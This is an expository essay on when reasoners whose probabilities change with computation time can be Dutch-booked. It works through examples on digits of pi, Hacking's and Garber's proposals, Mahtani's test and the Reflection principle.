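# Exploitability of reasoners whose beliefs change with thinking time

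## Why a reasoner's probabilities change as it thinks, and what exploiting it means

A reasoner with limited time to compute will often assign a mathematical claim one probability after a second of thought and a different one after an hour, even though it has observed nothing in between. Suppose the claim is that a particular digit far along the decimal expansion of pi is 5 or higher. After a second, the reasoner knows little except that half of the ten possible digits are 5 or higher, so its probability is 0.5. It then starts a program that computes the digit. Halfway through, the program has narrowed the possibilities to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the reasoner has no reason to prefer any of them. Four of those five would make the claim true, so the probability rises to 0.8. When the program finishes, it outputs 7, and the probability rises to 1.

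An old way to test whether someone's probabilities are consistent is to check whether an opponent could use them to win that person's money for certain. Frank Ramsey noted in 1926 that a cunning bettor could do this to anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, and in 1937 Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief that are safe from it "coherent". The test is harder to state for a reasoner that is still thinking. Its probability for the pi claim took three values during one computation, and an opponent might bet against any of them, or against the changes from one to the next.

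### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Someone can know exactly which program a computer runs and still not know what it will output. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this case in *Logical Induction* to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. She may not know the input, because it came from a coin toss she did not see. Or she may know everything about the set-up but not have worked out what the program will output, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even.

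Her uncertainty about the coin is empirical. She can't work out how it landed by thinking; she has to look, and can then use Bayes' theorem to revise her other probabilities. Her uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which concerns what follows from things she already knows, and which more computation alone could remove. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an extreme case in *Embedded Agency*. An agent could have an exact mathematical description of its universe, and so be empirically certain which universe it is in, but still be unsure of most of what the description implies. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold is unsure both what loads it will meet and what her equations imply for a given load.

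Standard probability theory has room only for the empirical kind. Its axioms, taken strictly, require certainty of every logical truth, a condition known as logical omniscience. By that standard, both 0.5 and 0.8 were wrong prices for the pi claim, since the claim followed from the definition of pi all along. The statistician Leonard Savage noted an odd consequence: to comply with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who took up the complaint, thought the problem entirely general. The same requirement applies to any consequence of anything the reasoner knows.

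So a reasoner who assigns a probability of 0.5 has violated the theory without doing anything obviously foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes a similar point about someone who must state odds on a logical truth and has no idea that it is one. Any probability below 1 exposes her to a sure loss, but given her ignorance, 0.5 seems more reasonable than 1.

### Prices as betting offers

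The betting test treats each probability as a price. A share in a claim is worth 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reasoner will either buy or sell a share at the price given by its probability, and the opponent chooses which.

P_t(A) is the price of claim A after t steps of computation. If A is the claim about pi, P_t(A) is 0.5 when t is small, 0.8 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. The reasoner's thinking budget is the amount of computation it does before it states a price. Because t counts only steps of computation, it stays the same if the reasoner sits idle for a week between two questions. Garrabrant and colleagues count in days instead, and their reasoner has more computing power each day than the day before.

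Garrabrant and colleagues date the prices for a reason that applies here too. Anyone can determine whether the sentence "1+1+1+...+1 is even", written out with a great many ones, is true by counting the ones, but they don't know the answer until they have counted. A theory that treats the answer as already known fails to distinguish what a person knows from what they could find out. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this mistake by having the reasoner write down its probabilities explicitly and refine them day by day.

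Now suppose an opponent buys one share at price p. The opponent gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false. Weighted by the reasoner's own probability, which is also p, the value of the trade is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

Each trade therefore looks fair to the reasoner, whichever side it takes. An opponent makes money by combining trades that add up to a loss for the reasoner, or by using information that the price leaves out to choose a side. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's prices but together lose it money however things turn out. By the Dutch book theorem, prices that violate the probability axioms always allow one.

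Real people can refuse such bets, and they may care about more than the total money at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 of them for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar wagers but refuse to take both. The betting test ignores this and assumes a reasoner that values every dollar equally and always trades at its stated prices. The test makes more sense as a way to find faults in a set of evaluations than as a model of the risk from real bookmakers. If a reasoner regards each of several bets as fair, but together they guarantee a loss, it has misjudged at least one of them, even if nobody ever offers the bets.

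### Three ways of losing money

The most obvious fault is setting prices that guarantee a loss, which any observer could compute from the prices alone. Suppose that after a second of thought the reasoner prices both "the digit is 5 or higher" and "the digit is 4 or lower" at 0.6. Exactly one of these claims is true, so one share of each pays 1 in total. The opponent sells the reasoner the pair for 1.20, pays out 1, and keeps 0.20. If both prices had been 0.4, the opponent would have bought the pair for 0.80 and collected 1. The only fact about pi the opponent needs is that each digit is from 0 to 9.

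A reasoner whose prices are all consistent with each other can still lose to someone who knows more. Suppose it prices the two claims at 0.5 each. An opponent who has already run the program to the end buys a share in "5 or higher" for 0.5 and collects 1. Demski and Garrabrant picture logic as a tree growing from the axioms, too large for anyone to explore completely, so someone who has explored branches the reasoner hasn't can win bets against it.

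Someone who has peeked at a coin will likewise win money from someone who has not, and nobody concludes that the loser's probabilities were incoherent. But the coin could have landed the other way and the bet would then have paid the loser, whereas the digit of pi could not consistently have been a 3. The loss on the digit is therefore certain across all logically possible outcomes, which makes the purchase of a single share a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit the point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, conclude that under de Finetti's definition a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks to make a Dutch book.

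A reasoner can also lose money through price changes that an opponent could have predicted. Suppose an opponent buys a share in the pi claim at 0.5 and sells it back at 0.8. This purchase and resale, called a round trip, gains the opponent 0.3 whatever the digit turns out to be. Whether it exploited the reasoner depends on what the opponent could foresee. The program could just as easily have narrowed the digit to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Only one of those five candidates makes the claim true, so the price would have fallen to 0.2 and the opponent would have been down 0.3. If the opponent could not tell which way the computation would go, it won a fair gamble and did not exploit the reasoner.

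Suppose instead that a reasoner always raises its price for "5 or higher" from 0.5 to 0.8 partway through a computation, whatever the computation has shown so far. An opponent who has seen this happen on a few digits can buy at 0.5 and sell at 0.8 on every later digit, gaining 0.3 each time, even if it knows less about pi than the reasoner does. The reasoner can lower the price of "4 or lower" to 0.2 as it raises the other to 0.8, so the fault appears only when one compares prices across time. Philosophers call this kind of scheme a Dutch strategy. The opponent places the bets at different times, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that the rule for placing them be available at the outset, so a lucky purchase followed by a rise in price does not count.

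### What an opponent may control

Every opponent chooses the claim, the side and the number of shares for each bet it offers. This choice alone is enough to profit from inconsistent prices, and an opponent who knows more than the reasoner can use it to profit even from consistent ones. Against a reasoner whose prices change as it thinks, an opponent may have other powers.

- **How long the reasoner thinks.** An opponent that sets the thinking budget can ask for a price after one second, let the program run to the halfway point, and ask again. If it has seen the same computation before, it knows in advance that the price will go from 0.5 to 0.8. If it can also put the reasoner back to where it was after one second, with no memory of the first trade, it can make the same 0.3 as often as it likes.

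- **In what order the reasoner receives proofs.** Some reasoners learn mathematics partly from theorems that others supply. Suppose the digit is 7, and the reasoner responds to each theorem by crossing out the digits it excludes and treating the rest as equally likely. An opponent first proves to it that the digit is not 0, 1, 2 or 3. Five of the six remaining candidates are 5 or higher, and the price climbs from 0.5 to about 0.83. The opponent then proves that the digit is not 5, 6, 8 or 9, which leaves 4 and 7, and the price drops back to 0.5. Every theorem was true, but the reasoner took no account of the fact that someone had selected them. Demski and Garrabrant report a related trouble in reasoners that start from a computable probability distribution over mathematics and update on whatever they prove, whose beliefs swing widely instead of settling.

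- **In what order the opponent asks its questions.** Imagine a reasoner with a slight bias towards whichever claim it hears first. Asked about "5 or higher", it answers 0.6, and it then prices "4 or lower" at 0.4 so that the two add up to 1. Asked in the reverse order, it gives 0.6 to "4 or lower" and 0.4 to "5 or higher". Each conversation is in order taken alone. An opponent that can question two copies of the reasoner buys "5 or higher" from one at 0.4 and sells it to the other at 0.6.

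Calling a reasoner exploitable or safe is therefore not very useful without describing the opponent. A criterion of exploitability must specify at least what the opponent knows, how much it can compute, and whether it controls how long the reasoner can think.

An opponent that knows every logical truth will beat any reasoner that doesn't, so a criterion that allows such an opponent counts every reasoner that hasn't finished thinking as exploitable. An opponent that sees only the prices, and knows only enough mathematics to see that two claims about a digit exclude each other, is too weak. A reasoner could price "5 or higher" at 0.99 and "4 or lower" at 0.01 for no reason, and this opponent couldn't exploit it because the prices add up to 1.

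Limiting an opponent's knowledge means little without also limiting its computing power. An opponent that starts out knowing no more about pi than the reasoner, but has a faster machine, will soon know the digit. Whether a loss is visible from the prices also depends on the observer. Anyone can see that a program's output on a given input cannot be both 0 and 1, but proving that two other claims exclude each other may take several hundred pages. If the prices of those claims add up to 1.20, an opponent without time to find the proof will see nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about the word "sure", which might or might not require that the reasoner itself be able to foresee the loss. The word cannot simply mean that somebody could always verify the loss by a mechanical procedure, because no such procedure can decide for every sentence whether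 it is a logical truth.

Garrabrant and colleagues choose an intermediate opponent for their logical induction criterion. They allow only trading strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. They also fix the timing of trades, though they emphasize this less. Days run in order, each trade uses the current day's prices, and no opponent can postpone or repeat a day. A reasoner that is safe under those rules may be exploitable by an opponent that decides when the reasoner stops thinking.

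## Sure-loss bets against a reasoner that does not know all of logic

The simplest opponent sees a list of prices, all stated at the same moment, and bets against them at once. Ramsey and de Finetti considered this case, and the axioms of probability amount to three rules for such a list. No price is below 0. A tautology, a sentence true by its logical form alone, has a price of 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices (additivity).

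By the Dutch book theorem, a list that breaks any of these rules allows a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If a list obeys all three rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument for the axioms needs both the theorem and its converse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. There would be little reason to obey the rules if a reasoner could obey them and still be certain to lose.

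To see how additivity works, take a number N with a thousand digits and three claims about it. A is the claim that N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, B that it leaves remainder 2, and C that 3 does not divide N. C is true exactly when A or B is, and A and B exclude each other, so additivity requires

P(C) = P(A) + P(B).

Suppose a reasoner prices A at 0.3, B at 0.4 and C at 0.5. The opponent sells the reasoner a share in A and a share in B for 0.70 in total, and buys a share in C from it for 0.50. If the remainder is 1 or 2, the reasoner collects 1 on A or B and pays out 1 on C. If the remainder is 0, none of the shares pays anything. Either way, the reasoner loses 0.20. If the price of C had been 0.9, the opponent would have reversed every trade and made the same profit.

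### Why immunity requires logical omniscience

Eells's objection that one unknown logical fact is enough for a Dutch book applies even to simple arithmetic. Suppose the reasoner has not done the multiplication and prices "37 × 43 = 1591" at 0.9. Anyone who multiplies can buy a share for 0.9 and collect 1, so the reasoner is certain to lose 0.1. It can fully protect itself only by pricing every such truth at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues express the same requirement by saying that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as confident in any true claim about a remote digit of pi as in 1 + 1 = 2, because the claim about pi follows from 1 + 1 = 2.

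No computer program can meet this demand. If a program states a price for every sentence of arithmetic, we can write a second program, Q, that looks up the price of the sentence "Q outputs 1". (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own code.) Q outputs 0 if the price is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so the sentence is true exactly when its price is 0.5 or less. Q always finishes, so an opponent only has to run it to learn which side to take, and wins at least 0.5.

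Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that a rule no computable agent can follow is not a norm for real agents. Real agents are therefore not required to know all of arithmetic. This argument does not excuse the price of 0.9, because Lopez-Wild sets aside limits of time and memory, and any computer can multiply 37 by 43. A reasoner that had only a second to answer needs a different defence.

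### Counting only the cases a reasoner has left open

A loss is "sure" if it occurs in every possible case, so the theorem depends on which cases count as possible, and the rules must use the same standard. Suppose the second rule covers only the tautologies of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A reasoner can then obey all three rules and still set too low a price for "if this apple is red, then something is red", which is a logical truth but not a propositional tautology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a sentence of this form to show that the converse theorem can fail.

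In 1967, Hacking used this dependence to propose that the cases that matter are the ones the reasoner has not yet ruled out, by observation or by thinking, even if some of them are logically impossible. A reasoner that has never connected A, B and C has to allow for a case in which N leaves remainder 1 and 3 still divides it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew later extended the idea to learning, and Lopez-Wild finds Hacking and Pettigrew's reply to the worry about omniscience compelling.

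The table shows what the reasoner gains or loses in each case from the same three trades as before, at prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

| A | B | C | Reasoner's result | What rules the case out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | +0.80 | A and B exclude each other |
| true | true | false | +1.80 | C means "A or B" |
| true | false | true | −0.20 | nothing |
| true | false | false | +0.80 | C means "A or B" |
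| false | true | true | −0.20 | nothing |
| false | true | false | +0.80 | C means "A or B" |
| false | false | true | −1.20 | C means "A or B" |
| false | false | false | −0.20 | nothing |

With all eight cases open, the trades are an ordinary gamble, and no prices between 0 and 1 allow a Dutch book, even if C is cheaper than A. Once the reasoner learns that C means "A or B", four cases remain. To avoid a Dutch book, the price of C must then be at least the larger of the other two prices and at most their sum, and 0.5 is still within that range. The price of C must equal the sum only when the reasoner also learns that A and B exclude each other. From then on, the reasoner loses 0.20 on the three trades in every open case.

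Hacking's bookie may therefore use only facts that the reasoner has also established. Prices must still lie between 0 and 1 for every claim. The other two rules apply only where the reasoner has recognised that a sentence is a logical truth, or that one claim is the disjunction of two mutually exclusive claims. For example, a reasoner who prices "37 × 43 = 1591" at 0.9 is not exposed to a sure loss until they do the multiplication.

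Unfortunately, the rule also allows a price of 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this type leave open how to assign probabilities before a proof arrives. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci has worried that the standard is empty, since for any claim there might be somebody who doesn't know enough to rule out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that the rule does constrain each particular reasoner. For example, someone who has proved a formula but, through some malfunction, still gives it a probability of 0.5 has broken the rule. I think calling the rule empty would concede too much, but it barely constrains the price of a claim that the reasoner is still working on.

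 Its grip is on how such claims relate to one another.

In 1983 Daniel Garber tried assigning probabilities to logical relations as well. His example was Einstein's theory of gravitation and a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. Physicists became more confident in the theory when they learned that it implied the drift. Ruling out the case where the theory is true and there is no drift cannot explain this, because nobody gave that case any probability. So "the theory implies the drift" needs its own probability. Suppose a physicist gives 0.2 to the theory being true and implying the drift, 0.1 to its being true and not implying it, 0.2 to its being false and implying it, and 0.5 to its being false and not implying it. The theory's probability starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 when the physicist learns that it implies the drift.

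Garber's bookie knows all of propositional logic but not which implications hold beyond it, and all three axioms still hold at the propositional level. Even at that level, deciding whether a finite list of prices is coherent is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the sentences. The problem is hard even for one sentence with a price of 1, because that price is coherent only if some assignment of truth values makes the sentence true.

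Pettigrew argues that a full account needs both devices. A beginner might have betting prices for a theory, a piece of evidence and "the theory implies the evidence" without knowing what "implies" means. None of these claims expresses what she has yet to learn, so she has to directly rule out the case in which the theory is true, the implication holds and the evidence is false. Pettigrew also wants to be able to criticise some ignorance of logic, and he uses a theorem about the value of information to say when a reasoner should have thought further.

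He says little about what it takes to rule a case out. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has suggested a mechanical way to do it. One program searches a set of sentences for a contradiction for a fixed number of steps and records whether it found one. A second program turns the record into prices. The bookie knows only what is on the record. Prices must still lie between 0 and 1. If the search has found a contradiction in "not A", the price of A must be 1. If it has found one between A and B, their prices must add up to the price of "A or B".

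Demski noticed that these rules use only contradictions within one sentence or between two, and he left open whether they are enough for a converse theorem. They are not enough if the bookie may use the whole record. For example, any two of the claims "2 divides N", "3 divides N" and "6 does not divide N" can be true together, but all three cannot. If the record contains only that contradiction, the rules allow a price of 0.9 for each claim. The bookie sells the reasoner all three for 2.70 and pays back at most 2.

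### Bets that never settle

All of these arguments assume that somebody eventually settles each bet. But a mathematical conjecture may never be proved or disproved, in which case a share in it never pays out. For example, the twin prime conjecture (T), which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is still open. In ordinary logic, "T or not-T" can be proved immediately, even though neither T nor its negation has been proved.

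Suppose a reasoner prices a conjecture T at 0.4, "not-T" at 0.3 and their disjunction at 1. By the usual argument, the opponent sells the reasoner the disjunction for 1 and buys T and "not-T" from it for a total of 0.70. If someone settles the conjecture, the reasoner collects 1 on the disjunction and pays out 1 on either T or "not-T", so it loses 0.30 overall. But the loss is no longer sure if the conjecture might never be settled, because in that case the reasoner collects 1 on the disjunction, pays nothing on T or "not-T", and ends up 0.70 ahead.

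The argument still works in the other direction. If the halves cost 0.7 and 0.6, the opponent sells both to the reasoner for 1.30 and buys the disjunction for 1. The reasoner must pay 1 on the disjunction and can collect at most 1 on the halves, so it loses at least 0.30. For claims that exclude each other, only an inequality survives, which mathematicians call super-additivity:

P(A) + P(B) ≤ P(A or B).

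Brian Weatherson's 2003 alternative keeps additivity and changes the logic. In intuitionistic logic, a proof of "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B, so "T or not-T" is not a theorem while the conjecture is open. A reasoner can price T at 0.4, not-T at 0.3, and "T or not-T" at 0.7. The missing 0.3 reflects the chance that nobody ever finds out whether T is true. Weatherson gave a Dutch book argument for these axioms, but it assumes a reasoner that knows all of intuitionistic logic. That logic also proves that 37 × 43 = 1591, so the reasoner that prices this equation at 0.9 still loses 0.1. Ordinary probabilities satisfy both weaker sets of rules. The possibility of unsettled bets therefore shows only that the sure-loss argument can't force a reasoner to have ordinary probabilities, not that those probabilities are wrong.

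Another approach is to change what a share pays for. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) attaches a game to each claim, in which the holder of the share plays the Verifier against a Falsifier. When the claim begins "there is a number", the Verifier names a finite set of candidates, and when it begins "for every number", the Falsifier names a finite set of challenges. Once no such phrases remain, anyone can run the remaining computation, and the Verifier wins 1 if the result is "true". For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier names a number and the Verifier looks for a pair of twin primes above it, so the Verifier can win even though nobody has proved the conjecture.

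A simpler scheme would let the holder exchange the share on day t for a version of the claim about numbers up to t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reject this scheme using the counterexample "some number is at least as large as every number". This sentence is false, but it is true of the numbers up to t, because t is at least as large as all of them, so the share would appear to win every day. In the game, the Verifier names some numbers, the Falsifier names a larger one, and the Verifier loses.

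The opponents in this market are programs that run in polynomial time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that prices converge, and that the price of a claim approaches 1 if some program can win the Verifier's side against every other program. A claim can be true even if no program can find the winning moves, and their theorem does not cover the price of such a claim. The shares now pay for being able to win an argument about the claim, which is close to the claim being true but not the same. In a real market, one side might also be more expensive to play than the other, which would affect the price.

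### Whether extra computation is inside information

Someone who has measured two sides of a right triangle can calculate the length of the third. Demski asks whether a bookie who has done the calculation exposes a fault in someone who hasn't, or whether the bookie has inside information, like a gambler with a tip about a horse.

Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* gives a counterexample to the natural answer that a true Dutch book is one the bookie can make knowing only the prices. Charlotte gives a probability of 0.75 to London's being a capital city, but is only 0.8 sure that this is her probability. A bookie who can see her probabilities pays her 0.80 for a bet that returns 1 if her probability is 0.75, and collects 1. The bookie needs no other information, yet Charlotte's only fault seems to be imperfect self-knowledge.

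Mahtani proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses money under every interpretation of the claims. Her bookie may know facts about the world and understands words like "all" and "not", but doesn't know what the other words mean. Suppose a man gives 0.6 to "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 to "not all whales are mammals". He pays 1.10 for the two bets and gets back exactly 1, even if "whales" means fish, so he is incoherent by this test. Charlotte isn't incoherent, because her bet would have won if "probability" had meant something else.

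By this test, the reasoner with the multiplication also avoids a sure loss, because if "×" meant addition, "37 × 43 = 1591" would be false and the reasoner would have made money. The bookie's knowledge of the product therefore counts as inside information. A rival approach, which Mahtani associates with Rachael Briggs, keeps the meanings fixed and varies the possible worlds. If "possible world" has its ordinary sense, the product is 1591 in every world, so the loss is sure.

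This escape is narrow, however. A short list of axioms for arithmetic implies that 37 × 43 = 1591 whatever the symbols mean. Suppose the reasoner prices a bet on the conjunction of those axioms at 1 and a bet on the equation at 0.9. The bookie sells it the first bet and buys the second at those prices, and the reasoner loses at least 0.1 under every interpretation. Only a reasoner that doubts the axioms, or has no price for them, can avoid this loss. All three probability axioms still pass Mahtani's test, as does omniscience about pure logic.

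Mahtani's test can also be too strict. "There are at least two things" contains only logical vocabulary, so no reinterpretation can make it false. A bookie who knows that it is true can inflict a sure loss on anyone who doubts it, though such a person seems deluded rather than incoherent. To fix this, she forbids the bookie any knowledge that would rule out a logically possible world. This leaves logical possibility unexplained, which she accepts because she isn't trying to define it.

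A more practical reason not to treat every sure loss as irrational comes again from the person who must state odds on a sentence without knowing whether it is a logical truth or a logical falsehood. If she sets a reasonable price of 0.5, she is certain to lose 0.5 to a bookie who knows the answer, whereas a wild guess of 0 or 1 might lose nothing.

If a reasoner is excused because its powers are limited, we need to know which limits count. Lopez-Wild reports a dispute about this between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr argues that theories of limited rationality excuse a poor memory but not a bias, and that only convention justifies the difference. Thorstad replies that the relevant limits are the fixed features of a mind's architecture, such as working memory capacity. On that view, a computer's speed would presumably count as an excuse, but a small thinking budget might not, since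 the same machine could have run for longer.

Demski is willing to give up the distinction between logical and empirical mistakes. A reasoner would learn not to misprice products the same way it learns that the sun rises every morning, and it would stop trading with a bookie who kept winning, whatever the source of the bookie's knowledge. There would no longer be a guarantee that the reasoner never accepts a Dutch book. The strongest guarantee left would be that its total losses to such mistakes stay within some limit.

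## Bets placed before and after thinking

An opponent who can bet both before and after the reasoner thinks for longer has two lists of prices to bet against. A change in price isn't a fault in itself, as with the lucky round trip on the digit of pi. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes an agent who pays 0.60 for a share in a claim and then, when new evidence lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.4, pays 0.60 for a share in its negation. The agent is now certain to lose 0.20, but nobody could have planned the loss.

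A diachronic Dutch book, also called a Dutch strategy, is a betting plan made at the start that earns the bookie a profit however things turn out. Mahtani therefore lets the bookie see the reasoner's prices only when they apply. A bookie who knew every later price in advance could take money from anyone who ever changed their mind.

### Plans for responding to evidence

The best-known diachronic Dutch book concerns evidence rather than thinking. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It supports conditionalization, the rule that someone who learns E and nothing more should adopt P(A | E), the probability of A given E, as the new probability of A. P(A | E) is the probability of "A and E" divided by the probability of E.

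Mahtani's example is a science student with a pet hypothesis. He thinks his experiment has a 0.2 chance of a positive result, and that a positive result would make the hypothesis 0.7 likely. But if the result is positive, he will get carried away and raise his probability to 0.9. Before the experiment, the bookie buys a share in the hypothesis from him for 0.70, and they agree to cancel the trade if the result is negative. If it is positive, the bookie sells the share back to him for 0.90, making 0.20.

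So far the bookie makes nothing if the result is negative. To profit either way, he also sells the student a ticket that pays 0.20 if the result is positive. The student will pay 0.04 for it, since 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. If the result is negative, the bookie keeps the 0.04. If it is positive, he pays out the 0.20 he made on the share and still keeps the 0.04.

Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that no such plan works against someone who conditionalizes. Both results depend on assumptions. The bookie has to know before the experiment that the student would go to 0.9. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the plan doesn't work against someone who has not settled on a rule in advance, and Gallow adds that it also fails against someone who picks new probabilities at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument counts only against planning to depart from conditionalization,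 not against a student who unexpectedly overreacts on the day.

The bookie also has to know what the student might learn. The standard argument assumes that the student will learn exactly one item from a list of possible pieces of evidence, and that only one item on the list can be true. Gallow shows that if the items can be true together, a bookie can exploit even someone who conditionalizes.

Suppose a reasoner has narrowed a digit of pi to 1, 2 or 3 and gives each a probability of 1/3. It knows that its next lemma will rule out either 1 or 3, but not both. If it conditionalizes on either "the digit is not 1" or "the digit is not 3", its price for a share in "the digit is 2" rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The bookie can therefore buy a share for 1/3 before the lemma is proved and sell it back for 1/2 afterward, without knowing which digit the lemma will rule out.

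The reasoner can avoid this by conditionalizing on the fuller fact that it received the lemma about 1. The price of 2 then stays at 1/3, provided that the two lemmas are equally likely to arrive when the digit is 2. But the reasoner then needs an opinion about how the lemmas are selected, as well as about what they state.

### Trusting a later price

Van Fraassen noticed in 1984 that the evidence in Lewis's book could be a fact about the agent's own later opinion. He used this to argue for a principle he called Reflection. If P_0(A) is the reasoner's price for A now and P_t(A) is its price after t more steps of thinking, Reflection requires that

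P_0(A | P_t(A) = r) = r.

The reasoner should treat its later self as an expert. Supposing that thinking will lead it to price the claim at r, it should already price the claim at r.

Let E be "after thinking, my price for A will be 0.6". Suppose the reasoner gives E a probability of 0.5, but its present price for A given E is only 0.4. It thinks that if it ends up at 0.6, it will have ended up too high. The bookie makes two bets before the thinking and a third afterwards:

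1. He buys a share in A from the reasoner for 0.40, and they cancel the trade if E is false.
2. He sells the reasoner, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if E is true.
3. After the thinking, if the price of A has become 0.6, he sells the reasoner a share in A for 0.60.

Each bet is fair at the reasoner's prices when the bookie offers it. The table gives the bookie's gain in every case.

| | E true, A true | E true, A false | E false |
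|---|---|---|---|
| Share bought for 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Ticket sold for 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Share sold for 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | no bet |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The bookie can make the first trade with ordinary bets. He can pay 0.20 for a share in "A and E" and another 0.20 for four-tenths of a share in "not E". If E is false, he gets his 0.40 back.

In general, let e be the probability of E, q the present price of A given E, and r the later price. The two trades in A make r − q if E is true. The ticket pays out r − q in that case and costs e(r − q), so the bookie always keeps

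e(r − q).

If q is larger than r, the bookmaker reverses all three bets and keeps e(q − r). In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) derives the same expression for the Dutch books against Reflection and conditionalization. The student loses 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.04.

### The martingale property

A reasoner that obeys Reflection at every price it might reach must set its present price equal to the average of those later prices, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is:

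P_0(A) = sum over r of r × P_0(P_t(A) = r).

This is the martingale property. The statistician Michael Goldstein and Skyrms both worked with the requirement as a rule about expected future prices. Zollman and Dorst (2024) give a simple case in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*. If an agent thinks her later probability for a claim is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2, her probability today should be 0.4.

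They also describe an agent who breaks the rule. She gives heads a probability of 0.5 and knows that she will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads, but will fail to react and stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected later probability is therefore 0.75. A bookie can exploit this by buying a share in heads from her for 0.50 and selling her, for 0.75, a ticket that pays whatever her price for heads is after the coin lands. He then sells the share back to her at that price and uses the money to pay what he owes on the ticket, which leaves him with a profit of 0.25.

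A reasoner that searches for proofs can easily make the same mistake. Suppose it prices a conjecture at 0.5 and thinks an hour's search has a 0.2 chance of finding a proof, which would raise the price to 1. If the price stays at 0.5 when the search fails, the expected later price is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a bookie can make 0.10. Failing to find a proof is evidence against the conjecture, so the price should drop to 0.375 after an unsuccessful search, which makes the expected later price 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5.

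The martingale property requires only that the reasoner not expect its price to rise or fall on average. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, compares this to the theory of efficient markets, in which share prices already include what traders expect, so nobody can predict the next change. Large changes are still allowed. While the program computes the digit of pi, the price of "5 or higher" can jump from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 1, provided that the reasoner thought a fall to 0.2 was as likely as the first jump, and then gave a one in five chance that the second move would take the price to 0. A rise and a fall also need not be equally likely. A claim priced at 0.9 will probably end at 1, but the less likely fall to 0 is nine times as large as the rise.

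The reasoner's present price must equal its expected later price for every claim, including claims about its own later prices. Checking a single claim can miss a fault. In the worked book, suppose the only other price the reasoner might reach for A is 0.2, and that it now thinks A is 0.4 likely in that case too. Its present price and expected later price for A are then both 0.4, but its prices for "A and E" don't match. The present price is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the reasoner can see its own price after thinking, the later price will be 0.60 if E is true and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.30. The difference of 0.10 equals the bookie's profit.

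### Reasons to distrust a later price

Few philosophers accept Reflection without qualification, because it sometimes requires clearly unreasonable beliefs. David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99% certain they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who has just taken it knows she will believe this in an hour, so Reflection requires her to believe it now. In an example from William Talbott, a woman eating spaghetti knows that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and will give it a probability of 0.1, since she has spaghetti about one night in ten, but this is no reason for her to doubt now that she is eating it. Similarly, a computer that is about to delete a proof to free some memory should be confident in the theorem while it still has the proof, even if it can predict that it will give the theorem a probability of 0.5 tomorrow.

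The bookie can exploit all of these agents with the three bets. If the agents are still sensible, either the bets don't show what they seem to, or the fault lies in something other than the agents' present opinions.

Christensen compares a person's earlier and later selves to two people who disagree. In his example, which Miller retells, a husband and wife share a bank account but disagree about the weather. If one prices a bet on rain at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, a bookie can buy the bet from the first, sell it to the second, and take 0.20 from the joint account. Neither spouse has been irrational, and Christensen sees no reason why disagreeing with one's later self should be worse.

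Briggs answers that inference and planning only work if a person's earlier and later opinions fit together better than two strangers' do. This allows people to change their minds, but rules out adopting a policy for doing so that already looks senseless. Comparing the two selves to strangers would also wrongly excuse the student who plans to overreact to his experiment. The comparison is weaker still for a reasoner that is only thinking, because if nothing goes wrong, the later self knows everything the earlier one knew and has done more work. The earlier self therefore has little reason to treat it as a stranger with rival opinions.

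Briggs argues that some Dutch books reveal incoherence and others only self-doubt. A Dutch book reveals incoherence only if the same bets would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where the agent had different opinions and would have turned the bets down. The bets against a reasoner that violates Reflection do not lose in all of these worlds. If A is true and the reasoner's later price was not 0.6, the first trade is void and the ticket loses 0.10, but the share bought for 0.60 gains 0.40, so the reasoner would have been 0.30 ahead. A reasoner that violates Reflection suspects that it will handle its evidence badly, and that suspicion may be correct.

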